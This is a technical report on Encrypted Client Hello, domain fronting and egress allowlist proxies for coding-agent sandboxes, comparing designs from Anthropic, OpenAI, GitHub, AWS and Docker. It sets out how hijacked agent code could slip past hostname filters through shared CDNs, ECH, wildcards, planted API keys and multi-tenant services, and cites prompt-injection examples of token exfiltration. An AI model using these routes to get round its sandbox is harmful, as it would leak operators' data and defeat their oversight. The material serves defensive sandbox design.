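### How ECH differs from domain fronting

A client that uses domain fronting shows another customer's hostname, usually without permission. With ECH, the CDN itself publishes the encryption key, supplies the public name and decrypts the real one. Amazon's 2018 complaint that strangers were masquerading as its customers doesn't apply to ECH, because the visible name belongs to the CDN.

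The CDN rules that stop fronting don't stop ECH either. When a client uses ECH to reach forum.example, the inner SNI and the Host header both name forum.example, so the server finds no mismatch. Cloudflare's *Handshake Encryption* (2021) stresses that nobody can use ECH for domain fronting, because a request for a domain that doesn't match the connection will fail. But that depends on the provider, because RFC 9849 governs the handshake and each CDN decides whether to check the Host header afterwards.

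Domain fronting became known as a way to reach blocked sites, while ECH is meant to stop networks from learning which sites people visit. ECH can also help against censorship, but governments have found ways to block it. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that Russia blocks handshakes containing Cloudflare's public name, and that China and Iran seem to target encrypted DNS instead. Russia's method should do less collateral damage than blocking Cloudflare's addresses, since people can still reach the same sites without ECH.

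### How widely sites and browsers use it

In a study presented at the 2026 IFIP Networking conference, Hajda and colleagues repeatedly looked up the DNS records of 13.4 million domains between August 2024 and February 2025. The domains came mostly from lists of popular sites. By February 19, 2025, about 1.1 million of them (8.2%) supported ECH. Cloudflare, which had turned ECH on by default for free accounts in August and September 2024, served all but roughly a hundred of these (99.99%).

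Adoption then seems to have levelled off. According to Lantern's summary of a 2025 study by Niere and colleagues, the number of ECH configurations advertised among the top million sites fell from about 180,000 in November 2024 to about 150,000 in April 2025. Hajda and colleagues counted 154,981 such sites that July. All these figures predate the final standard, and other providers may have adopted ECH since.

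Hajda and colleagues analysed Firefox data from April to September 2025 to measure how much clients use ECH. On a typical day, about 21% of users made at least one ECH connection. But Firefox made only about 180 million real ECH handshakes a day, compared with more than 60 billion that carried the dummy version, a ratio of about 0.3%. These counts leave out HTTP/3 connections, so they may understate ECH's share.

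The researchers also measured how much privacy remains when a browser loads a whole page. In July 2025 they used an automated copy of Firefox to visit 150,778 sites that advertised ECH. They counted a hostname as private only if the browser used both ECH and encrypted DNS for every relevant request.

| Requests included | Sites with no exposed hostname |
|---|---|
| The first connection | 97.28% |
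| All requests to the site's own registered domain | 91.10% |
| Requests to any domain in the chain of redirects as well | 85.25% |
| Every request on the page, including to outside services | 0.26% |

Many of the failures on a site's own domain came from subdomains. In 5,207 cases the browser used ECH for at least one request to the domain but never for a particular subdomain, often one beginning with www, cdn or api. The 0.26% figure makes ECH look worse than it is, because most of the additional exposed names belong to trackers and other outside services. The researchers don't know whether an observer could work out the main site from those names.

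The 97% figure is the most relevant to an egress filter, which has to allow or block each connection as it opens. A script that sends data to one site doesn't load adverts or images that might later reveal where the data went.

An operator's approved sites may also be less likely to use ECH than an attacker's site. Cisco's *Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) Defense Strategies* (2025) puts adoption at 4.2% among the 10,000 most popular sites and 9.2% among the top million, though the two figures come from different datasets. Cloudflare's *ECH Protocol* says that free accounts get ECH by default, while customers on other plans can choose whether to use it.

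### What an SNI filter and an explicit proxy can still check

A filter that reads the SNI may find only the public name. If it enforces a blocklist, it lets the connection through. Cato Networks' *Website Hosted on Cloudflare Bypasses the Cato Firewall* describes this problem for a customer who had blocked a category of sites. Without decrypting the traffic, Cato's firewall could tell that the connection went to Cloudflare but not to which website.

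With an allowlist, the immediate problem is that the filter can block approved sites. If the public name cdn.example isn't on the list, the filter blocks the connection even when the agent is trying to reach the approved shop.example. The operator then finds that an approved site won't load and sees the name of a trusted CDN in the log. Adding cdn.example to the list would fix the outage, but it would also permit forum.example and every other site with the same public name. At Cloudflare, more than a million domains shared one public name by early 2025.

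Leaving cdn.example off the allowlist isn't a complete defence either. The client sets the outer name, as it does with any SNI, and "TLS Encrypted Client Hello" (Rescorla et al.) makes it optional for the server to check that name. A filter that reads only the SNI therefore can't tell which tenant receives a connection that uses ECH.

An explicit proxy instead gets the hostname from the client, which must name the site it wants in a request for each connection, before any TLS handshake begins. The proxy checks that name against the allowlist, looks up the address itself and connects. ECH can't hide the name from this check because the client must provide it to get a connection. Approved sites keep working, and the operator doesn't have to add cdn.example to the allowlist.

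However, the proxy has checked only the name that the client requested. If it doesn't decrypt the traffic, it can't read the data it passes along, and the client may start a handshake for forum.example with the same edge server. Without ECH, the proxy could catch this by comparing the SNI with the requested name, but with ECH it would see cdn.example whether or not the two names matched. An explicit proxy still limits which addresses the agent can reach, but not which tenant it reaches on a shared server.

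An explicit proxy makes ECH easier to suppress because the proxy does the DNS lookups, so the operator can cut the sandbox off from DNS altogether. That removes the usual source of ECH keys, but RFC 9849 also allows a client to have the key built in.

### Ways to turn ECH off and what they cost

Most firewall makers recommend first having the DNS resolver remove the ECH key from its answers, so that ordinary software connects with a readable SNI. Niere, Lange and colleagues confirmed in *Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) in Censorship Circumvention* (2025) that interfering with DNS is effective for censoring ECH, and the same method works for a company.

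Cloudflare warns that editing these records can cause failures for clients that use DNSSEC, which uses signatures to reveal tampering with DNS. It prefers that networks withhold the whole record. The risk was small in early 2025, when Hajda and colleagues found signatures on only 15 of the 1.1 million ECH records. Palo Alto Networks' *DNS Resource Record Type Control for Advanced DNS Security* (2026) recommends blocking every record type that supports ECH. That is simpler, but clients also lose the other connection settings in those records.

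Control over DNS works only if clients use the operator's resolver, so Cisco advises blocking encrypted DNS to outside resolvers. On an office network, this gives the employer a record of every site that staff look up. The privacy concern is smaller in a sandbox that runs only the operator's agent.

Browser administrators can turn off ECH. Mozilla's *DisableEncryptedClientHello* describes a policy, available since Firefox 127, that stops the browser from using real ECH, though it still sends the dummy field. Microsoft offers a similar policy for Edge but calls it a "temporary measure" that it will replace. The advice for Chrome conflicts. Chaser Systems' *Disabling Encrypted ClientHello in Google Chrome, and Why* recommends disabling ECH where inspecting domain names is acceptable, while a security checklist published by Tenable, *2.22 Ensure 'Enable TLS Encrypted ClientHello' Is Enabled*,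 recommends keeping it on. An operator who applies a standard checklist to an agent's browser could therefore enable ECH without meaning to. These settings also apply only to the browser, and an agent can write its own client.

Turning off Firefox's default use of encrypted DNS may no longer be enough to prevent ECH. Networks can do this with a special DNS answer, and Cloudflare's documentation says it also prevents ECH. But Mozilla's *Security/Encrypted Client Hello* explains that since version 129, Firefox can get ECH keys through the operating system's ordinary DNS, except on Macs. A network that relies on the special answer should therefore also remove the keys from its own DNS answers.

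Blocking ECH connections outright breaks the most websites. Smoothwall's *Ensure BYO users with Encrypted Client Hello ECH are filtered*, a guide for administrators who filter personal devices, warns that blocking its ECH category also makes legitimate sites unreachable. Fortinet's *Block or allow ECH TLS connections* describes a block that should make browsers fall back to sending a readable hostname, but a Fortinet support page covers cases where users got an error instead. Cisco tells customers not to block ECH this way because some browsers do not fall back and others may take up to two minutes to do so.

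Cisco prefers to have the firewall intercept the handshake. The firewall answers as cdn.example, using a certificate that the client trusts, and removes the ECH field from the message it forwards. The client then treats ECH as switched off and retries with the real name, which the firewall can check. This avoids the long delays but adds to the firewall's workload and requires control of the client's machine, so it doesn't work for guests' devices. Unless the firewall decrypts the second connection too, every network between it and the CDN can read the real name.

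### The dispute over privacy and visibility

Supporters of ECH point out how much a list of hostnames reveals. Cloudflare says the timing of connections to a bank shows when someone manages their money, and argues that the set of sites a person regularly visits probably identifies them. Mozilla's *Understand Encrypted Client Hello (ECH)* describes the unencrypted name as a gap in protection that people may assume they already have. APNIC (2025), the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, notes that ECH doesn't give the CDN any new information about users, because the CDN could already see their connections.

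Supporters also have a reason to make ECH hard to turn off. If any network could disable it with a simple signal, an internet provider could do so to profile its customers. Cloudflare raised this concern in 2021, while acknowledging that schools and companies had a real problem with filtering. It hoped they could move their filters to encrypted DNS resolvers. That could work for a school's browsers, but hijacked code can connect directly to an IP address without a DNS lookup.

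Network defenders answer that ECH removes a check they use every day. Cisco says that functions such as blocking known malicious domains and choosing which connections to decrypt depend on the SNI. It also cites ECHidna, malware that researchers at NTT Security Holdings found in early 2024 in attacks on Japanese organisations. ECHidna used ECH to hide its communication with the attackers, so its traffic looked like ordinary connections to a CDN.

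Stein (2025) goes further in *ECH Considered Harmful*, arguing that ECH mostly fails to protect privacy and severely hampers the detection of malicious traffic. The document is an individual draft, and Stein works for Allot, which sells traffic-analysis products to network operators. The privacy claim is hard to reconcile with Hajda and colleagues' finding that the first connection kept its hostname private at 97% of sites, though the exposed subdomains and redirects show that the protection is far from complete.

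The two sides also disagree about how useful the SNI was before ECH. Mozilla says that reading it passively "has never been effective against malware", because malware can put a false name there. Cisco agrees that the SNI is easy to fake, but says its firewalls check the name against the server's certificate. That check is much weaker on a CDN, because the edge server holds genuine certificates for many customers' names. Mozilla is largely right about deliberate deception on shared servers, but ECH also hides the destinations of plenty of malware and misconfigured software that would otherwise put the real hostname in the SNI.

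Much of the dispute over ECH depends on who owns the machine. *draft-campling-ech-deployment-considerations*, an individual draft about the effects of ECH on schools, companies and public networks, quotes an earlier IETF document that sharply distinguishes companies that monitor their own data from internet providers that look at customers' traffic. An operator who turns off ECH inside an agent's sandbox is in the company's position. The privacy argument for ECH is strongest on the public internet, and the operator can keep that protection there by using a proxy that decrypts the agent's traffic, checks the real hostname, and then uses ECH for its own connection to the site.

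## Allowlist proxies in coding-agent sandboxes

Few agent sandboxes use a decrypting proxy by default. Four of five current designs allow or block connections based on a hostname that the filter can read without decrypting anything. The fifth decrypts traffic by default, but its documentation is unclear about whether the proxy uses the decrypted content to stop domain fronting.

### Five designs and the name each one checks

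Four of the designs put an explicit proxy outside the sandbox and block most other ways out. To reach an HTTPS site, the client names the host and port in a CONNECT request. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic checks them and, if it approves, copies encrypted data in both directions, which is called a tunnel. The remaining design uses a firewall in the network path that reads the SNI from the TLS handshake.

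The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is off until the user turns it on. It then covers the shell commands the agent runs. On Linux these commands have no network connection of their own, and on macOS the operating system by default blocks every connection except the one to a proxy on the user's machine. The proxy checks the hostname the client gives it and doesn't terminate TLS by default. The list of allowed domains starts empty, and a command that needs a new domain normally has to wait for approval.

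Claude Code's allowlist doesn't cover all of the agent's network traffic. The built-in tool for fetching web pages and the local programs that give the agent extra tools run outside the sandbox, under separate rules. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the proxy allows connections to unlisted hosts unless the operator turns on a setting that blocks them. The agent may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox unless the operator forbids it. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended work and recommends running all of Claude Code inside a stronger boundary.

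OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, blocks network access by default for commands it runs on the user's machine. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, restricting connections requires turning on both network access and the proxy. Turning on network access alone lets commands connect directly to any host. With the proxy on, an empty allowlist blocks everything. OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* lists TLS termination as optional and off by default, so the proxy ordinarily uses the host in the client's CONNECT request to decide whether to allow an HTTPS connection.

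Codex tasks in OpenAI's cloud first run setup scripts with full internet access, then start the agent with none by default. Before the agent starts, the service also removes any secrets that the operator configured for setup.

GitHub built its firewall for agents that run in GitHub Actions, its service for automated jobs. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the agent runs in one container (an isolated environment with its own network settings), and Squid, an open-source proxy, runs in another. Rules in the agent's container redirect web traffic to Squid even if a program ignores its proxy settings, and rules on the host machine drop any traffic that escapes the redirection. If Squid crashes, the agent loses its connection. In one passage, GitHub says Squid checks the SNI against the allowlist, and in another it says Squid checks the host in the CONNECT request, but the client supplies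 both. Squid doesn't decrypt HTTPS unless the operator turns on an option called SSL Bump.

AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* describes a firewall-based design for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service that gives agents a browser, a code interpreter and a place to run. The operator puts these tools in a part of the cloud network with no direct internet access and routes their traffic through AWS Network Firewall. The firewall checks the SNI, or the Host header for plain HTTP requests, against the allowlist. The client supplies both values, and decryption is optional. The operator can also filter by category, such as social networking, but AWS uses the SNI to match domains to categories too.

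Pages on an approved site may not load properly because some of their files come from a CDN's domain, so AWS suggests in its walkthrough that operators add the required CDN domains to the allowlist. If an operator adds the CDN's whole domain, the list also allows access to other customers' subdomains, which is the kind of pattern PromptArmor warned about.

Docker's *Network policies* describes agent sandboxes that run in small virtual machines, each with a filtering proxy on the host machine. The proxy terminates TLS by default, using a certificate authority that the sandbox trusts, and checks "the host in the request", which the client supplies, against its policy. The default policy permits everything except private and local addresses, so an operator who wants an allowlist has to choose one.

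Docker's names for its two modes reverse the usual meaning, which makes it easy to choose the wrong one. Its "allowlist mode" permits all traffic except what the operator blocks, and its "denylist mode" blocks all traffic except what the operator permits. An operator who wanted an allowlist and chose by name would get a nearly open connection. Docker wrote this description for an experimental version that required its desktop program. Anthropic now describes Docker Sandboxes as a standalone product, so the details may have changed.

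| Design | Value checked | TLS termination | Unlisted hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's shell sandbox | Host the client requests from the proxy | Off by default, experimental | Usually need approval |
| Codex on the user's machine, proxy on | Host the client requests from the proxy | Off by default | Blocked |
| Agent firewall for GitHub Actions | SNI or host in the CONNECT request | Off by default | Blocked |
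| AgentCore behind Network Firewall | SNI, or Host header on plain HTTP | Off by default | Blocked |
| Docker Sandboxes | Host in the request | On by default | Allowed by default, except private addresses |

### The makers' warnings

Anthropic says that because its proxy relies on the "client-supplied hostname" and doesn't inspect the encrypted connection, code in the sandbox may be able to use domain fronting or a similar technique to reach hosts that aren't on the allowlist. It advises operators who need a stronger guarantee to run their own proxy that terminates TLS and inspects the traffic, and to install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox.

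When an operator replaces the built-in proxy with its own, Claude Code's allowlist, approval prompts and check for local addresses no longer apply to traffic that goes to the operator's proxy. An operator who only wants to inspect requests could therefore lose the allowlist by accident. A company can instead keep the built-in proxy and have it forward approved connections to a corporate proxy elsewhere on the network. The allowlist then still applies, and the corporate proxy can decrypt the traffic.

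AWS's warning covers more than fronting. Network Firewall identifies destinations by the SNI and Host header, not by IP address, so AWS cautions that traffic with manipulated headers could get past the filter. This gap is wider than the one in an explicit proxy, which limits the agent to the addresses of approved names. If a firewall checks only the SNI, the agent can connect to an attacker's server while naming an approved site in the handshake, and the server can accept the connection. A CDN's rule against fronting doesn't prevent this, because the traffic never reaches the CDN.

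AWS calls the SNI filter "the first layer of a defense-in-depth approach". For high-security deployments, AWS suggests adding DNS filtering or address rules for critical blocked destinations. The address rules seem weak for an allowlist, because an operator can't know an attacker's address in advance. Checking the SNI name against the server's certificate, as Cisco says its firewalls do, would address more of the problem.

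OpenAI's main technical warning is about DNS rebinding. Before Codex allows a hostname, it looks up the address and blocks the connection if the lookup fails or returns a private address. But whoever controls the hostname's DNS records might then return a different address for the connection itself. OpenAI calls its check "best-effort" and recommends adding a lower-level network control if hostile DNS is a concern. Claude Code's proxy makes a similar check and blocks an approved hostname if it resolves only to local addresses. To save time, Docker skips the address check for hosts the operator has explicitly allowed.

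OpenAI's *Permissions* adds that domain rules don't determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy. Anthropic says that any sandbox with network access can still leak data the agent can read.

Docker's warning is harder to interpret. Docker says domain fronting may get past its filter and calls this "inherent to HTTPS proxying". But it also says that the proxy decrypts HTTPS by default and "cannot detect domain fronting or other evasion techniques" in traffic for hosts that an operator exempts from decryption. This implies that the proxy can detect fronting in the traffic it decrypts.

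The two statements are consistent if the proxy decrypts traffic but doesn't check it for fronting. A proxy that approves a tunnel by name and can't read the request inside can't prevent fronting. A proxy that decrypts can read both the tunnel's host and the request's host, but it stops a mismatched request only if its software compares the two names and refuses. Docker doesn't describe such a comparison. "The host in the request" could mean the host in the CONNECT request or the Host header inside the encrypted one, and Docker also writes that the filtering doesn't inspect traffic content. The proxy has another reason to decrypt, which is to insert login credentials for certain services, and this doesn't require comparing names. It's also possible that the fronting warning is left over from a version that didn't decrypt.

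Until Docker clarifies this, operators should assume that Docker's proxy may let fronted requests through. They can test their installed version with two hostnames they control.

All of these limits remain even when the software works as designed, so fixing bugs doesn't remove them. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in the package beneath Claude Code's sandbox. Before version 0.0.16, the package failed to enforce the network restrictions if the policy listed no allowed domains. A patch like that can't let a proxy read the Host header inside a tunnel it doesn't decrypt.

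### How TLS termination can bound the tenant

Suppose an operator has approved shop.example, and hijacked code in the sandbox tries to send data to forum.example on the same CDN. A proxy that terminates TLS can stop it in these steps:

1. The operator creates a certificate authority and installs its certificate in the sandbox, so that programs there accept certificates the proxy signs.
2. The client asks the proxy for a connection to shop.example, and the proxy finds that name on the list.
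3. The proxy doesn't pass the client's handshake to the CDN. It answers the handshake itself, with its own certificate for shop.example.
4. The client sends its request. The proxy reads the Host header, finds forum.example and refuses.

If the Host header is shop.example, the proxy looks up the address, opens a second TLS connection, checks the retailer's real certificate and forwards the request. The CDN receives only this second connection, with an address and SNI chosen by the proxy, so the CDN's rule for mismatched names doesn't affect the result. ECH can't hide the destination either, because the client's handshake ends at the proxy.

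The published code of Zerobox, a tool for sandboxing commands, shows that a proxy needs little code to enforce the approved hostname inside encrypted requests. After decrypting a request, its network proxy, which is derived from Codex's, compares the Host header with the name it approved for the connection and returns an error if they differ. If they match, the proxy still replaces the client's header with the approved name. This replacement would send a request to the approved site even if the client had omitted the header.

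When the code refuses a request over a hostname mismatch, it only writes a warning to the general log, though it adds several other kinds of refusal to a record of blocked requests. An operator who watched only that record would miss the clearest sign of attempted fronting.

A proxy can be stricter about mismatches than a CDN. The CDNs had to allow for connection reuse, but Zerobox's proxy makes a separate certificate for each host. A browser connected to login.shop.example through the proxy should not reuse that connection to request images.shop.example. Most benign mismatches should therefore disappear, and any mismatch that remains should trigger an alert.

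Decryption adds little protection against fronting if the proxy doesn't compare the Host header with the destination name. Suppose the proxy decrypts the request, leaves forum.example in the Host header, and forwards it over a new connection to shop.example. The proxy has then made the fronted request for the client, and only the CDN's matching rule can stop it.

Claude Code's experimental setting for TLS termination may have this weakness. The setting lets the proxy replace placeholder credentials with real ones, and Anthropic notes that it adds no content filtering, so an operator shouldn't count on it to catch a mismatch. AWS Network Firewall decrypts traffic with a certificate that the operator configures, then applies the operator's rules to the contents. One of those rules should restrict the Host header. Rules that search request bodies for passwords or personal details don't check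 that header, and they can't recognise data that the sender has already encrypted, as Tor does.

### The costs of decryption

Some programs accept only particular certificates for a site, a practice called certificate pinning, so they break when a decrypting proxy presents its own. GitHub chose Squid without decryption partly for this reason. Decryption might have caught stolen data in request bodies, but it would also have required a certificate in the agent's container.

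Docker lets the operator exempt hosts or address ranges, for which the proxy opens an ordinary tunnel and checks only the host and port. Each exemption brings back the original problem for that host. If shop.example needs one and shares a CDN with forum.example, the operator depends on the CDN again. Exempting a shared provider's address range is riskier. It would be safer to exempt only hosts with their own servers, or to run the program that needs the exemption in a separate sandbox that contains no secrets.

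Other compatibility fixes can remove more protection than decryption adds. On macOS, some command-line tools written in Go may fail to verify certificates inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic suggests running these tools outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access and no proxy. Operators who already use a decrypting proxy can instead use a setting that weakens the sandbox's network isolation.

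The decrypting proxy is itself a target for attackers, as it is on an office network. In a coding-agent sandbox, attackers could use it to get source code, access tokens and possibly the agent's exchanges with its model provider. It is a more valuable target if it also stores real credentials so that the agent never handles them.

The certificate authority's private key also needs protection, because anyone who has it can impersonate any site to programs that trust the authority. GitHub's firewall limits this risk by creating a new authority for each session when an operator turns on decryption, with a certificate valid for one day at most. Only the agent's container trusts the authority, and the firewall deletes the key afterwards. A thief would have very little time to use the key, so the risk is much smaller than when a company installs one long-lived certificate on every laptop.

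Programs in the sandbox also can no longer check a site's real certificate themselves. If the proxy checks certificates poorly, for example by accepting expired or forged ones, every program behind it becomes less safe. Speed is a smaller concern, since GitHub describes the overhead as slight.

### What each type of filter bounds

The table shows whether each main type of filter limits which machines and which tenants an agent can reach. None of them controls what an approved tenant later does with the data.

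| Filter | Does it bound the machine? | Does it bound the tenant on a shared server? |
|---|---|---|
| Address rule | Yes | No |
| Firewall that reads only the SNI | No | No |
| Explicit proxy that reads only the client's CONNECT request | Yes, to addresses of approved names | No |
| Explicit proxy that also requires the SNI to match that request | Yes, to addresses of approved names | Only if the CDN refuses mismatches and the client doesn't use ECH |
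| Proxy that decrypts but doesn't compare names | Yes, to addresses of approved names | Only if the CDN refuses mismatches |
| Proxy that decrypts, compares names and opens its own connection | Yes, to addresses of approved names | Yes |

A CDN's ban on domain fronting doesn't protect an explicit proxy that reads only the CONNECT request. The CDN never receives the hostname in that request, so it finds no mismatch to reject when the SNI and Host header both name forum.example.

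A proxy could close part of this gap by requiring the SNI to match the hostname in the CONNECT request. This check would not require decrypting traffic or installing certificates, and it would not interfere with certificate pinning, but it would not work for connections that use ECH. An operator could block ECH connections inside an agent's sandbox, though some approved sites might then need a workaround.

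### The case for a plain hostname list

A plain hostname list is still a useful control for most operators, and it is easy to run. It needs no certificate authority, works with pinned certificates, and leaves the connection encrypted all the way to the site. GitHub's version requires no changes to the agent. A small team can set one up in a day, while a decrypting proxy requires someone to maintain its keys and exceptions.

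The allowlist also stops the simplest thefts, which are probably the most common. In GitHub's example, an attacker comments on a bug report, telling the agent to fetch a page from the attacker's site with an access token in the page's address. The site isn't on the list, so Squid refuses the connection before the client sends the address containing the token. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives another example, in which a bug report contains a command that sends details of the latest code change to an outside server. A hostname list that didn't include that server would stop this theft too.

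Some other simple controls, such as restricting request types, are less reliable. Codex's cloud service can limit the agent to three types that normally only retrieve information. That would stop the theft in OpenAI's example, which uploads data, but not the one in GitHub's, which puts the token in the address of an ordinary page request.

Getting past a hostname allowlist through a shared server takes an attacker much more work. The attacker has to guess which hostnames the operator approved, find one on a CDN that will also serve the attacker's site, and get the agent to run code written for the bypass. Someone who plants the same text in hundreds of public projects doesn't know any one victim's allowlist. But popular package registries are easy to guess, and an attacker targeting a particular company may be willing to do the work.

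Allowlists also prevent accidents that involve no attacker. A coding agent may install a package that reports usage statistics to its developer, or follow outdated instructions to a download site that has changed hands. An operator who sees the blocked connection can decide whether it was necessary.

That decision is easier with good logs, which a hostname filter can produce without decrypting anything. Docker's log separates blocked from allowed traffic and lists each host with the rule that applied, the number of requests and the time of the latest one. AWS recommends keeping both alert logs, which record blocked connections, and flow logs, which cover the rest. When a company manages Codex centrally, the OpenAI proxy can issue an event for each decision. These events omit full web addresses because they could contain private data.

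GitHub writes that Squid logs the full web address of a refused connection. That seems to be wrong for the default mode, since the proxy can then read only the domain and port, according to GitHub's own comparison. An operator investigating an attempted data theft would know where the agent tried to connect but not what it tried to send.

Refused requests are the most valuable entries in these logs. An agent that has worked with the same six hosts for weeks and suddenly requests an unfamiliar one has either received a new kind of task or followed someone else's instructions. The log of allowed traffic is much less useful against domain fronting, since it shows only the approved name. Request counts don't help much either, because a single request can carry a stolen key.

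OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar policy for the company's own use of Codex. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. This is reasonable evidence that a list is practical for everyday work at a large software company, but it doesn't show how well the list would resist a determined attacker.

AWS advises operators to limit agents to the specific endpoints they need instead of opening broad categories, but broad lists are more convenient. An operator who gives a Codex cloud agent internet access can choose a preset list called "Common dependencies", which has 71 entries, including package registries, code hosts and the main domains of several large technology companies. The preset saves a lot of trial and error, and each entry is probably useful to someone. But few projects need all 71, and removing an unneeded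 entry leaves the operator with one fewer site whose hosting arrangements and other users they have to worry about.

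## Permitted hosts that serve many customers

A proxy that decrypts an agent's traffic and compares hostnames can ensure that a request reaches an approved service. But the service may hold data for millions of separate accounts, often behind a single hostname, so hijacked code can send data to an outsider's account even when every hostname in the request is correct.

### How an approved host lets outsiders in

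PromptArmor's warning about wildcards applies to cloud storage. If the operator's build files are in a storage container at acme.storage.example, the wildcard *.storage.example also allows access to every other customer's container, so the allowlist should include only that exact name.

Operators should also check how their filter matches patterns. In Docker's proxy, an entry for storage.example doesn't cover its subdomains, and *.storage.example doesn't cover storage.example itself. When several rules match, the proxy applies the most specific one, so an operator can block the whole domain and permit one exact name beneath it. Permitting the whole domain and blocking known bad names fails because an attacker can always register a new name.

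Wildcards can also get onto a list while the agent is working. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews many actions in place of the user. The agent can attach a list of extra hosts, including wildcards, to a single command. The second model reviews the hosts together with the command, and any approval ends when the command does. A hijacked agent could therefore request a wildcard, and only the second model could refuse it. An operator who has deliberately chosen exact names should use one of the settings that lock the allowlist, because Claude Code then refuses these extra hosts.

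Allowlisting an exact hostname doesn't prevent leaks through package registries, code hosts and document services, because outsiders can read what an agent publishes there. PromptArmor notes that an attacker can also store new instructions on a code host for a hijacked agent to collect. Some document services host forms, and an agent can send data to a form's owner just by requesting a specially prepared link, which may not look like an upload.

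Allowlisting an exact hostname also can't stop planted text from supplying an attacker's API key. Most cloud services accept uploads under any customer's key, and so do AI model providers, whose customers all use the same few hostnames. An operator might manage without a particular document service but can't block the model provider, because a coding agent needs it at every step.

### Why decryption doesn't identify the account

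TLS termination lets the proxy read the whole request, but the account can appear in the hostname, the path, the credential or the body, depending on the service. The credential is often a random string that only the service can match to a customer. A proxy would need separate rules for each service, and for some services no rule would work.

Companies face this problem when employees use personal Google accounts at work. Google's *Block access to consumer accounts* explains that companies can't solve it by filtering web addresses, because traffic from an approved account "goes to the same URL" as the traffic they want to block.

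An operator therefore has to find a hostname that belongs to only one customer, get the service to check the account, or keep the agent off the public service.

### Exact resource names

If each customer's storage has its own hostname, an allowlist entry for that exact hostname can limit the agent to one container. The proxy can enforce this without decrypting traffic, but if it reads only the SNI, it relies on the provider to reject requests whose Host header doesn't match the SNI. Other services put the container's name in the path, after a hostname that all customers share, so the proxy has to decrypt each request and check the path as well.

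An exact hostname can also pass to a different customer. AWS warns that if a business partner deletes a bucket (AWS's term for a storage container), someone else may create a new one with the same name. The operator's unchanged allowlist would then permit uploads to a stranger's bucket. AWS suggests a rule that requires the bucket to have the right name and belong to the partner's account. A network filter usually can't apply this rule, because the hostname doesn't show which account owns the bucket.

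Allowlisting a storage container by its exact name also doesn't limit who can read it. If the company has made its own bucket public, for example to distribute software, anyone can read the data an agent writes to it.

### Headers that name the approved customer

Several large services let a company specify which customers' accounts can be used from its network. The company's proxy decrypts each request, adds an HTTP header that lists the approved organisations, and re-encrypts it. The service refuses access if the account's organisation isn't listed. Providers often call this a tenant restriction. They built it mainly to stop employees from using personal accounts, but an agent that uses an attacker's key from planted text poses much the same problem.

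The operator depends on the provider to enforce this rule, just as it depends on a CDN to check for mismatched names. But providers designed the rule for the company whose network sends the traffic, and they document it for that company's administrators.

Services differ in whether they check only sign-ins or later requests too. Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* explains that a header added by a company's proxy protects only sign-ins. If planted text supplies an access token, which shows that someone has already signed in, the agent can skip the sign-in. Microsoft also offers checks on data access, some still in preview, but the fullest version runs on managed Windows devices. A cloud-based version works on any operating system but checks data access only for Microsoft Graph, a programming interface to Microsoft's services. A Linux sandbox would therefore get much less protection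 than the name "tenant restrictions" suggests.

Anthropic's header covers more of the cases that matter for agents than OpenAI's does. According to Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*, it applies to web and app access, API keys, and OAuth tokens (which let a program act for a user), so it should block a planted key from an unlisted organisation. OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a header for requests to ChatGPT's domain. OpenAI's API uses a different hostname, so that header may not restrict API keys.

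Google Cloud's *Configure organization restrictions* describes a header that lists approved organisations, and Google Cloud decides each request "based on the organization being accessed". This should stop hijacked code from using the company's own credentials to write to an outsider's storage, which a check on the user's identity alone would miss. Data Center Knowledge's *Multi-Tenant and Cross-Tenant Threats in Google Cloud and Beyond* warns that tenant restrictions leave this route open, but it describes the header as a check on which organisation a user logs in to. That description fits Microsoft's proxy version better than Google's account of its feature. An operator can test whether the header blocks these writes by trying to write from one organisation it owns to another that isn't on the list.

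| Service | What the header limits | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Sign-in with accounts outside the listed domains | Services that need no sign-in |
| Microsoft, through a company's proxy | Sign-in to unlisted organisations | Anonymous access, and tokens from an earlier sign-in |
| ChatGPT | Access to unlisted workspaces | Logged-out use, unless the proxy blocks it separately |
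| Claude | Web, app, API-key and OAuth access by unlisted organisations | Whatever a listed organisation's account may do |
| Google Cloud | Access to resources in unlisted organisations | Services outside a published list |

Anonymous access is a serious gap for forms and shared documents. A public form may not require an account, in which case there is none to compare with the header. A proxy can block the anonymous part of a service by its web address, as OpenAI recommends for logged-out ChatGPT, but only if that part has its own address.

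Google Cloud's restrictions apply only to the services it lists as supported, and they have two settings. The strict setting blocks all access to storage in unlisted organisations, which breaks websites that keep images and other files in public storage at Google. The looser setting allows reading from outside storage but restricts every other request. Staff who browse the web all day probably need the looser setting, but an agent with a few approved sites may not. The strict setting is safer for such an agent because a request to read a file can also carry data.

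#### Setting the header safely

The proxy has to control the header's value. If it adds the header only when none is present, hijacked code can supply its own list of approved organisations. Anthropic therefore tells customers to have the proxy overwrite the header on every request, and Google Cloud gives similar advice.

Services handle mistakes in the header differently. Anthropic and OpenAI reject requests with a malformed header, so an administrator who mistypes the list will soon find out. Google's coding assistant skips the check if the header contains no valid domain, according to Google's *Control Network Access to Gemini Code Assist with User Domain Restrictions*. A typing error could therefore remove the restriction without producing an error message. Operators should test any such header with an account that the service ought to refuse.

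If the header is missing, the restriction doesn't apply. Anthropic explains that its version for government agencies works only through the header, and only for traffic that passes through the agency's proxy. Any host that the operator exempts from decryption therefore loses the protection. OpenAI's desktop and mobile apps, for example, use certificate pinning, so companies have to add their own certificate to the apps' list before the proxy can insert the header.

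Only services that recognise such a header can enforce it, and adding one for any other service will normally do nothing. A Microsoft documentation page tracked in Entra Diff's *Configure Custom Headers* (2026) lists headers for ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub, among others, so this approach covers some of the hosts that coding agents use most.

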